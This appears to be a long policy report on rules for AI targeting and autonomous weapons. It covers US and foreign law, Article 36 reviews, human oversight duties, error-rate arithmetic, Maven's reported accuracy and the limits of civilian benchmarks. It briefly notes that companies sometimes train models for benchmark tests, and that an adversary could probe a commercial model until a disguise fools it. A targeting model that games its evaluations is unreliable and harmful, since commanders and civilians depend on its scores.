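- The system gives its controllers adequate data for monitoring.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The records could make the largest practical difference. If a drone hit a school bus, investigators could use them to check whether it had misread an image, relied on an old map or followed a mistaken instruction. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. This would ease the secrecy problem, because legislators could learn of a recurring fault before it caused a disaster.

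The draft would ban the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop AI from choosing or recommending nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally but rely on a target list that software had drawn up.

Senator Mark Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The bill uses it together with "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that the text does not detail what such judgment would look like. The bill's requirements mostly concern the machine, such as a way to stop it. They do not specify how long a person must consider a target or what evidence they must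 examine, so a commander who is able to stop the machine may still see no reason to do so.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a robotics command, so it was not trying to slow adoption. A requirement for human supervision could still matter in combat, where jamming may cut a drone off from its operator. The drone could continue its attack after losing contact if the system only has to be capable of supervision, but not if an operator must be able to supervise it throughout.

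The House wrote a shorter version that would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave it more discretion. The House passed its whole defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Congress had apparently not settled the final text by 3 December, when members were still weighing chip controls for the bill (Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons are therefore not law, and it is unclear which of them will survive negotiations with the House.

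### The staff who apply the rules

The directive gives much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created this office in 1983 so that someone independent of the armed services would judge their weapons tests. The office oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the systems under its oversight meet them, and sets requirements for collecting data after the weapons are fielded.

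In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that no statute required. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The department then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request, according to Liang, while the Senate committee was giving the office more work.

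The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so halving the office's staff reduces testing by less than half. The smaller office might also work faster if it had been duplicating the services' work, but unless half its earlier effort was wasted, it can only examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely. Independent examination is most useful when a service badly wants a weapon and has an incentive to overlook a poor result. The separate office for responsible AI was also short of staff in early 2026.

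In early 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon also began to close down its work on reducing civilian harm, while Hegseth was presenting "lethality" as the department's priority. His predecessor, Lloyd Austin, had adopted a plan to reduce such harm in 2022, and the department later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff of about 30 were meant to help commanders understand where civilians were and to learn from past mistakes. Congress had established the centre in law, so the department could not abolish it alone, but it could still remove most of the staff.

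Commanders have a duty to take precautions in attack even without specialist advice from these offices, but faster targeting makes that advice harder to replace. If software doubles the number of proposed targets while fewer people study the civilians nearby, each target gets less scrutiny under the same written rules.

### Britain, China and the European Union

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but did not rule out AI in weapons. Its more detailed rules, JSP 936 (2024), apply to military AI generally, including decision aids, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. They require defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks. Britain is vaguer than the United States about autonomous weapons. A House of Lords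 committee urged the government in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) to adopt a working definition of them, but the government declined.

China has no known published equivalent of the American senior review. Its 2021 position paper on military AI urged governments to show restraint and keep weapons under human control, but did not describe how China's own forces approve a weapon. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover the army's internal tools. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gives no evidence. Chinese secrecy makes it hard to test that accusation or to trust China's assurances.

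The European Union has the most extensive civilian AI law of the three, but its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the act's preamble, national security is the responsibility of member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must still comply with the act for the civilian product.

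The EU's one binding rule on autonomous weapons limits what the European Defence Fund can pay for. The fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over target selection and engagement. It can still fund defensive countermeasures. The rule goes further than the American directive, but it restricts only the fund, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

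### Faster review as responsible policy

Officials who want faster reviews argue that delay can also kill people, because a base may go undefended against drones while lawyers and engineers consider a new interceptor. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it refuses to let "a slow-moving bureaucracy" hold up its response to drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which had no part in writing the Pentagon's orders, also complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

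The argument is strongest for software. If a targeting program has a known fault, soldiers may have to keep using the faulty version while the corrected one waits for approval. A one-week review could then be safer than a six-month one, if it checks the same things. The 2023 directive already calls for automated testing wherever feasible and for weapons that engineers can correct quickly.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied to Hegseth in a June letter (Gallego, 2026). He warned that hasty changes could lead to attacks on American troops, and that an ally might respond to an accident by withdrawing access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks. His argument appeals to the military's own interests, so it does not depend on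 how much weight the Pentagon gives to foreign civilians.

Both sides could accept a faster review if the Pentagon achieved it with more testers, better test ranges and earlier access to new models. They disagree about skipping steps to save time. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's guidance of 5 November, which directs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The guidance still requires legal reviews, but the corrected version dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review", and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

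Recording the harm from delay is sensible, because an ordinary review may leave it out. But an official's refusal of a request now leads to a report to the task force, while approval of a bad weapon may leave no comparable record until something goes wrong. The Senate's incident repository would help correct that imbalance. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the coming update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

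## Legal arguments over whether decision aids need rules of their own

A targeting program can largely determine whom an army attacks, even if it fires no weapon itself. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such programs unless they form part of a weapon, the Geneva texts mostly leave them out, and lawyers disagree on whether states must review them as they would a new missile. In the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that autonomous weapons execute targeting decisions, whereas decision aids inform them. An autonomous drone that mistakes a bakery for an ammunition store attacks the bakery, but if a decision aid makes the same mistake, someone has to believe it and act on it before it does any harm. Much of the legal dispute is about how much protection that extra step gives.

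### Weapon, means or method of warfare

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the protocol defines none of these terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, which in law are acts of violence against an adversary. A program that ranks buildings commits no violence, so it is not a weapon by itself, but it could still be an integral part of a weapon system. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, identifies incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors in one continuous sequence, so Buchan counts its software and missiles as a single weapon system. Requiring a commander to approve each strike arguably interrupts that sequence.

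"Means of warfare" is a wider category. Buchan uses a definition that covers equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force, even if the equipment is not a weapon. On that basis he concludes that the Israeli programs that proposed people and buildings as targets in Gaza need review, although people made the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need review. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* supports a similar conclusion on different grounds, treating AI that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method" of warfare.

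Opponents of this reading can point out that lawyers long treated "means" as another word for weapons. "Direct impact" is also hard to limit, since radios and weather forecasts improve attacks too. A general-purpose language model might both draft memos and rank targets, and no reviewer could examine everything it might do. A program is also not inherently unlawful, as poison gas is, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on how the commander uses the program's advice.

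These objections are stronger against reviewing every program than against reviewing only those used for targeting. Article 36 covers use in "some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a program with conditions. A lawyer might clear it to find tanks in open desert but forbid officers to rely on it to identify people in a town. A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) goes further, calling for reviews of all "technologies of warfare". That would settle the argument about terms, but it could cover far more equipment than most legal offices could examine.

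How lawyers classify a decision aid matters most for the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The Pentagon's policy would require a review of Maven if lawyers classified it as part of a weapon system, but not if they classified it only as a means of warfare.

Elsewhere, non-compliance may be a larger problem than definitions. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. It can also be unclear whether a particular state conducts reviews. Buchan lists Israel among those that do, but according to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israel, unlike the United States, does not.

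### Two proposals for the Pentagon's definitions

In June 2026 Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS proposed a new American definition of an autonomous weapon. It would cover any "agent", whether a munition or the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. They were thinking of software that merges sensor feeds, assigns drones to targets and may eventually decide when to strike. They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by function, so it should not matter whether a drone or a program performs that function.

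The paper leaves the scope of the proposal unclear. The formal definition covers only software that can engage a target without an operator. But Bondar and Mande also write that under their proposal the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that only recommends buildings as targets. Most current decision aids would come under review only on this second reading. Bondar and Mande also urge the Pentagon to field such software quickly and warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

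The July article in Just Security proposes that the Pentagon keep its categories but specify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and which category "agentic warfare" belongs in. The contractor Scale AI uses that term for AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The table compares how the current directive and the two proposals would treat four systems. "Covered" means that the system counts as an autonomous weapon, which normally requires senior review.

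| System | Current directive | CSIS | Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that recommends buildings and has no link to a weapon | Not covered | Covered only on the wider reading | Pentagon would clarify its status |
| Program linked to armed drones that can fire without approval, but set to wait for it | Arguably covered | Covered | Pentagon would clarify its status |
| Program that sends targets straight to armed drones | Covered as part of the combined system | Covered in its own right | Covered as now |
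| Swarm searching for tanks that have left an approved formation | Unclear | Covered if the swarm can select targets itself | Covered if the Pentagon defines target groups narrowly |

Both proposals leave "select" undefined. Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether the word in the American definition means "detect". If a program examines 10,000 buildings and shows a commander one, it has done most of the selecting in any ordinary sense. Some weapons, such as the American Patriot missile system, can fire with or without an operator's decision, so Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers look at how people and machines divide the work in each use.

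A clearer definition would not prevent hasty approval, because a program may remain a decision aid however quickly the commander accepts its advice. In that case, the main legal protection for civilians is the commander's duty to take precautions.

### What a commander must check

Suppose a program recommends attacking a building it identifies as an enemy command post. Under Article 57, the commander must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective. The CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances also include the time available for verification, which software can increase or reduce.

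Four analysts who each work ten hours a day can handle 20 buildings a day if each building takes one hour to find and one to check. If a program takes over the finding, they can spend two hours checking each of those 20. But if it proposes 200 buildings and headquarters wants a decision on all of them, the analysts have 12 minutes to check each one.

The reason for the hurry should determine whether less checking is excusable. If the enemy is about to launch missiles from the building, less verification is feasible. A backlog that the army created is a weaker excuse, because the commander could approve fewer strikes. A defender of the faster pace might reply that military considerations count and that destroying 200 command posts in a day could shorten the battle, but this argument depends on the targets being command posts, which the analysts were supposed to establish.

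The ICRC warns that a person who launches an attack solely on the basis of a program's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". The law requires that person to consider all the information reasonably available, including the program's advice. But the ICRC also thinks that software could help forces take precautions, for instance by tracking civilians and warning troops of their presence. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of decision aids likewise expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. If an army has a reliable tool for finding civilians, using it may become a feasible precaution, which would raise the legal standard, even though the same technology can also make that standard harder to meet.

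The commander also needs to know how often the program is wrong. The law sets no maximum error rate, and an overall accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buildings in a town are in military use. The program finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 99 buildings. It has classified almost 99 per cent of the buildings correctly, but 99 of its 189 recommendations, just over half, are wrong. In a town of the same size with 10 military buildings, the same program would flag 9 of them and about 100 civilian ones, so about one recommendation in twelve would be right.

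A commander can see the danger without understanding the program's mathematics. The useful figure is the share of its recommendations that have proved wrong for the same kind of target in the same kind of place. The commander should also know how recent the data are because, as the ICRC notes, training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins and the enemy changes its behaviour. Without any of this information, a commander will struggle to judge how much checking a recommendation needs.

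Analysts must also check the recommendations against evidence the program did not use. If independent drone footage lets them reject nine in ten of the false recommendations in the first town, and they keep all the true ones, about one approved target in ten will still be civilian. If they consult only the database that caused the program's errors, they may reject almost none of the false recommendations. A second program that uses the same database would be no better at catching them. The ICRC warns that when several decision aids feed into one process, an error in one can spread to the others.

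### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Reviewers can test one rifle and expect the next thousand to behave much the same, but a targeting program may behave differently after an update even though its name and screen stay the same. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

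If a supplier releases a new version every three months and a single team needs five months to review each one, the reviews fall further and further behind. The team finishes reviewing the fourth version in month 20, eleven months after its release, and by then the supplier has released three more. The army can use old software, use unreviewed software or make its reviews faster. Old software can become unsafe if the enemy changes its vehicles or learns to disguise them.

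Lawyers disagree on when Article 36 requires a new review. Buchan argues that a state needs one only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software to attack enemy networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia's official guide favours reviewing an autonomous weapon throughout its life, including while it is in service. Buchan's rule would save work, but it is hard to apply to machine learning because it may take testing to find out whether retraining has materially changed a program.

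In practice, repeated review could combine the two approaches. Every update would be tested on a fixed set of old cases, to reveal any lost abilities, and on recent cases from the place where the army intends to use it. A large change in the results, or a new kind of target, would trigger a full legal review. Engineers would also need to keep the previous version ready in case the new one failed. Reviewers would then tell commanders the program's limits. Buchan describes an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but poorly at high speed in bad weather. The review should produce a checklist that prevents the vehicle's use at high speed in bad weather.

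Wood and Hamilton want to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies while engineers are still developing the product. This could prevent expensive mistakes, but the advisers would contribute only at the company's discretion. They could not replace an independent review, because a state that buys a weapon may not rely on the seller's assurance that it is lawful. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces are already adopting AI faster than they can test it, and "the battlefield has become a testing ground".

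### When no single person made the mistake

Suppose the two-storey building was a clinic, and the strike killed 12 people. A contractor had trained the program on too few pictures of clinics, and an intelligence officer had left an old entry in a database. An analyst who had 12 minutes to check the match confirmed it, and the commander trusted the analyst. Nobody intended to attack a clinic. Blanchard and Bruun discuss this as the "many hands" problem. AI can make the problem worse because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the program recommended the building.

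States agree that legal responsibility stays with people and governments and cannot pass to a machine. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Convicting an individual is harder because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and lawyers disagree on whether recklessness is enough. Many lawyers think a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions does not break the law, so even the state may owe nothing. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm even when their attacks were lawful.

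This responsibility gap is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff, using outdated maps, identified the wrong building. Software could widen the gap by adding contractors and data suppliers to the chain, and by letting each person assume that somebody else has checked. It could also narrow the gap by recording which version made each recommendation, which data it used, and who approved the strike and when. The Senate's bill would require some of these records for the systems it covers.

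Autonomous weapons raise a different difficulty. In Just Security's example of a swarm that hunts for scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law. With a decision aid, a commander approves the actual target, so investigators at least have a person to question.

### Whether existing law is enough

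Lawyers who consider existing law sufficient can argue that Article 57 already applies to every attack, whatever software the planners used. A government that ignores its duty to review weapons may well ignore a new treaty. A treaty would also need a definition of decision aids that included Maven but left out spreadsheets, and negotiating that definition could take years. National policy can change faster. Britain's rules on military AI already cover decision aids, and the Pentagon could extend its directive to them without waiting for other countries.

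Those who want new law reply that the current duties are too vague to enforce, since governments can decide for themselves whether a targeting program needs review and how much checking is feasible. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the advocacy group Article 36, calls for rules that stop AI from being "the primary basis for life and death decisions". It also argues that people should be able to refuse the use of their personal data in targeting, and that states should disclose the AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

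The "primary basis" rule would be hard to apply. If a program found the building and a drone crew then watched officers enter it for an hour, lawyers could argue over whether the program's output or the crew's observations were the primary basis. Disclosure would be easier to verify, though armed forces would resist it.

The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* summarises a more cautious submission to the United Nations by four academics. They asked states to reaffirm human legal reasoning, recognise how subtly software can influence judgment, and expand international discussion. The ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but for military AI more broadly it starts from existing law and would add legal, policy or practical measures where necessary.

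Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for diplomats, who could add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or deal with them only as part of military AI in general. The first option would draw on a decade of expertise but could overload talks that have yet to settle whether their text will be binding. A separate process could cover the subject properly, but it would need time and money and might produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons. The third option is the most flexible but would probably yield only general principles.

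The case for new rules on reviews and records is stronger than the case for another general statement about human judgment, because commanders already have to verify their targets. Existing law lacks a clear duty to review software that proposes targets, to test it again after significant changes, and to keep evidence of how people used it. A government could adopt all three duties by itself. A treaty would be needed mainly to bind governments that would not adopt them, and several of those have also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

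## What civilian benchmarks can say about military use

Armed forces publish almost nothing about how often their targeting programs are wrong, but companies and research groups publish many test results for civilian AI. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. These results are good evidence that civilian AI is improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that a model can tell a barracks from a school.

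### How fast civilian models have improved

The research institute Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that have taken several of them. Models that do better on the harder benchmarks score higher. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that feature.

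Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page calls a value on this scale, taken alone, an abstract number. Results on particular tasks are easier to interpret. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 88 per cent a few months later (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best success rate rose rapidly, from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), but the best model still failed about five projects in six.

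High benchmark scores don't always mean good performance, even in civilian office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and the leaders earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to grade and to companies sometimes training models for the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index, later tried Epoch's tasks too, but neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

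A single score can also hide differences between fields. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Some benchmarks are also poor. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

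The index mainly ranks general-purpose language models. Maven started with specialised image-recognition software, which the index does not score, so a gain of 14 points a year is a poor measure of how much better the military has become at spotting missile launchers. The gain is more relevant to the newer parts of Maven, where language models sort and summarise information.

### Reliability on easy tasks

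Most benchmarks reward a model for solving something difficult once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The same five could solve every group of questions when allowed several attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

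Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. These results suggest that better reasoning may not make up for poor visual perception, which matters because much of targeting begins with an image.

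Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the 86 per cent is not a failure rate for easy tasks in general. The result is better evidence of where leading models are unreliable than of how often they fail.

Small error rates matter more when software repeats a task many times. If a program reads each image correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read 20 images without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. An army could run the program several times on each image and send any image with conflicting readings to an analyst. That would catch many of the inconsistent errors Kelly and colleagues found, but probably not all the errors that matter.

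*EarthRecord* (2026), a civilian test of how well models track changes on the ground in satellite images, shows why running a model several times may not expose all its errors. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 226 questions three times each. It was right every time on 193, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Comparing the three runs would expose the 13 inconsistent results, but if the model repeated the same wrong answer on the other 20, an army might take the agreement for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra was wrong every time on 34 questions and gave mixed results on 18.

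### From a test set to a battlefield

Even a reliable model can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, whom Air Force Times quoted in March 2026. Simpson blamed the training data. An operator who had set the software to show only matches above, say, 80 per cent confidence would have gained little protection, because the confidence figure was far too high.

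Benchmarks also lack an enemy who tries to defeat the system, as a tank crew does when it covers its tank with branches or parks it under a bridge. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the same reporter that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, but Matviyuk has no obvious commercial reason to understate what such software can do. If an army relies on a commercial model, its enemy may be able to buy the same model and test disguises against it until one works.

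A model may also interpret an image correctly and still misidentify the target because an outdated database entry lists a clinic as a barracks. Benchmarks rarely detect this kind of error because their designers set the correct answers in advance, and a building's use can change overnight.

In war, there are often no verified answers against which to check a targeting program. Software engineers can run code to see if it works, but a bombed building may lie in enemy territory, and the assessor may have only pictures of rubble. Nobody may ever check the buildings that the program wrongly ignored. Analysts usually label the images used to train and test the program, so a score of 95 per cent may mean that it agrees with the analysts 95 per cent of the time, including where they are mistaken.

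### Rare targets and false alarms

An overall accuracy figure is most misleading when military buildings are rare, and a benchmark with equal numbers of military and civilian buildings can hide this problem. Suppose a program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. The table shows its results for 100,000 buildings. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Military buildings among 100,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
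|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The program distinguishes the two kinds of building equally well in every row, but when there are 1,000 military buildings, only about 16 per cent of the buildings it flags are military.

For nine in ten flags to be right in the same town, the program would have to cut its wrong flags from 4,950 to about 106, which means classifying about 99.9 per cent of the civilian buildings correctly. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent would remove 98 per cent of the wrong flags, though it looks like a small gain on a chart of benchmark scores.

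Armed forces can reply that they do not attack everything a program flags, and a good independent check would remove most of the false alarms. They also seldom search a whole town without other intelligence. If intercepted signals narrow the search to an area where one building in ten is military, 68 per cent of the buildings the program flags will be military, even before any check. Reviewers therefore have to examine the whole procedure, because the software's accuracy score alone cannot show how many civilians are at risk.

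### Maven's reported accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for an American targeting system are old. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributed these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), published on 29 February, probably summarises the same report. It opens with an exercise in the summer of 2020, in which soldiers of the army's 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the software's choice of a decommissioned tank as a target. The comparison is therefore probably almost three years old, and the tests behind it may be older.

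"Correctly identifies" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software finds 60 of 100 tanks and flags nothing else, in which case the army misses 40 tanks but the software endangers no civilians. It could also mean that 60 of the software's 100 flags are tanks and the other 40 are buses, which would make it dangerous. The 84 per cent for analysts is just as ambiguous. Even so, the drop below 30 per cent suggests that a single average would mislead a commander working in fog.

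Maven's software also correctly identified people, cars and types of building in drone video about 60 per cent of the time in 2017, a few days into its first trials in the Middle East. Just over a week after it started work, following several updates, the rate was about 80 per cent, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The tests behind the two 60 per cent figures probably used different images and objects, so the figures do not show that Maven failed to improve for years. The 2017 trial suggests that engineers can correct some errors quickly once they have seen the place where soldiers will use the software, so the first days in a new place may be the most dangerous.

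Newer accounts describe improvement without measuring it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft once reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles" because finer ones were too hard. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, while the software sometimes had only three pixels to work with. Manson said the algorithms improved from 2022, when the United States used them to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. In one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans pointed it out. But Manson gave no figure when the interviewer asked how accurately Maven now identifies military targets.

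The public knows more about how widely the military uses Maven. Manson counted more than 25,000 accounts in March 2026, and by September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but at 5,000 a day, a 1 per cent error rate would produce 50 wrong entries a day for somebody to catch.

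### Tests built for military and foreign-policy decisions

A few public benchmarks are closer to military work. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, helped publish xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes. Developers can use it to test whether a program finds trucks, ships and buildings. The labels describe what an object is, but under the law of armed conflict, whether it is a lawful target often depends on how people are using it. For example, a truck carrying ammunition may look the same in a satellite image as one carrying flour.

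CSIS's 2025 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark tested seven language models on what a state should do in 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model in the test recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

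These models are now long out of date, but the result shows a limit of general scores. Epoch AI rates the versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that period as similar in general ability, within about six points of one another, yet their advice on the use of force differed noticeably. However, the benchmark measures a model's preferences, and most of its questions have no agreed right answer. It doesn't test skills such as reading satellite images, so a cautious model could still mistake a clinic for a barracks. Longer simulated crises with language models raise similar questions about escalation.

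A benchmark must also give stable results to be useful. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) argues that if a model's choices vary between identical runs, or change when researchers alter an irrelevant detail, the score will not predict the model's behaviour even within the test. A military planner would want to know, for example, whether a model would still recommend a strike if the prompt were reworded without changing its meaning.

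### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars also make dangerous decisions in unpredictable places, and outsiders can judge them far better than they can judge targeting systems. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the American company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, so outsiders have some data to check it against.

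Regulators can also act on what they learn. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. The state could respond to a particular fault in particular conditions, despite the cars' good overall safety record.

No public error rate exists for the American systems that propose targets. Jon Bateman, the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast, asked how these systems work, "or do they work at all?", and answered, "The government won't tell you." Calculating a figure comparable to Waymo's would require a count of errors, such as civilian buildings wrongly recommended or struck, and a total, such as all the buildings the system assessed, as well as the error rate of analysts doing the same work without the system. The Pentagon's own testers may have such figures, and Congress may see some of them. But no independent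 regulator can order a commander to stop using Maven in towns until its makers fix a fault that occurs there.

The comparison favors cars in one respect, because their performance is easier to measure than a targeting system's. People don't try to trick Waymo's fleet every day, roads change slowly, and a crash usually leaves witnesses who can talk to the police. Even a conscientious armed force would therefore publish figures with wide margins of uncertainty.

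### Secrecy and human error

Armed forces have good reasons to withhold detailed results. If the Pentagon announced that its software missed launchers under a certain kind of netting, an enemy would use that netting. Even the reported drop in performance in bad weather might help an opponent decide when to move its tanks. These reasons are much weaker for broad figures, such as the share of recommendations that analysts reject or an annual rate of confirmed mistakes, especially if the Pentagon published them after a delay. They also do not justify hiding detailed results from legislators and auditors with security clearances. The Air Force disclosed the 25 per cent result for its own experimental program, so officials sometimes consider such a figure safe to release.

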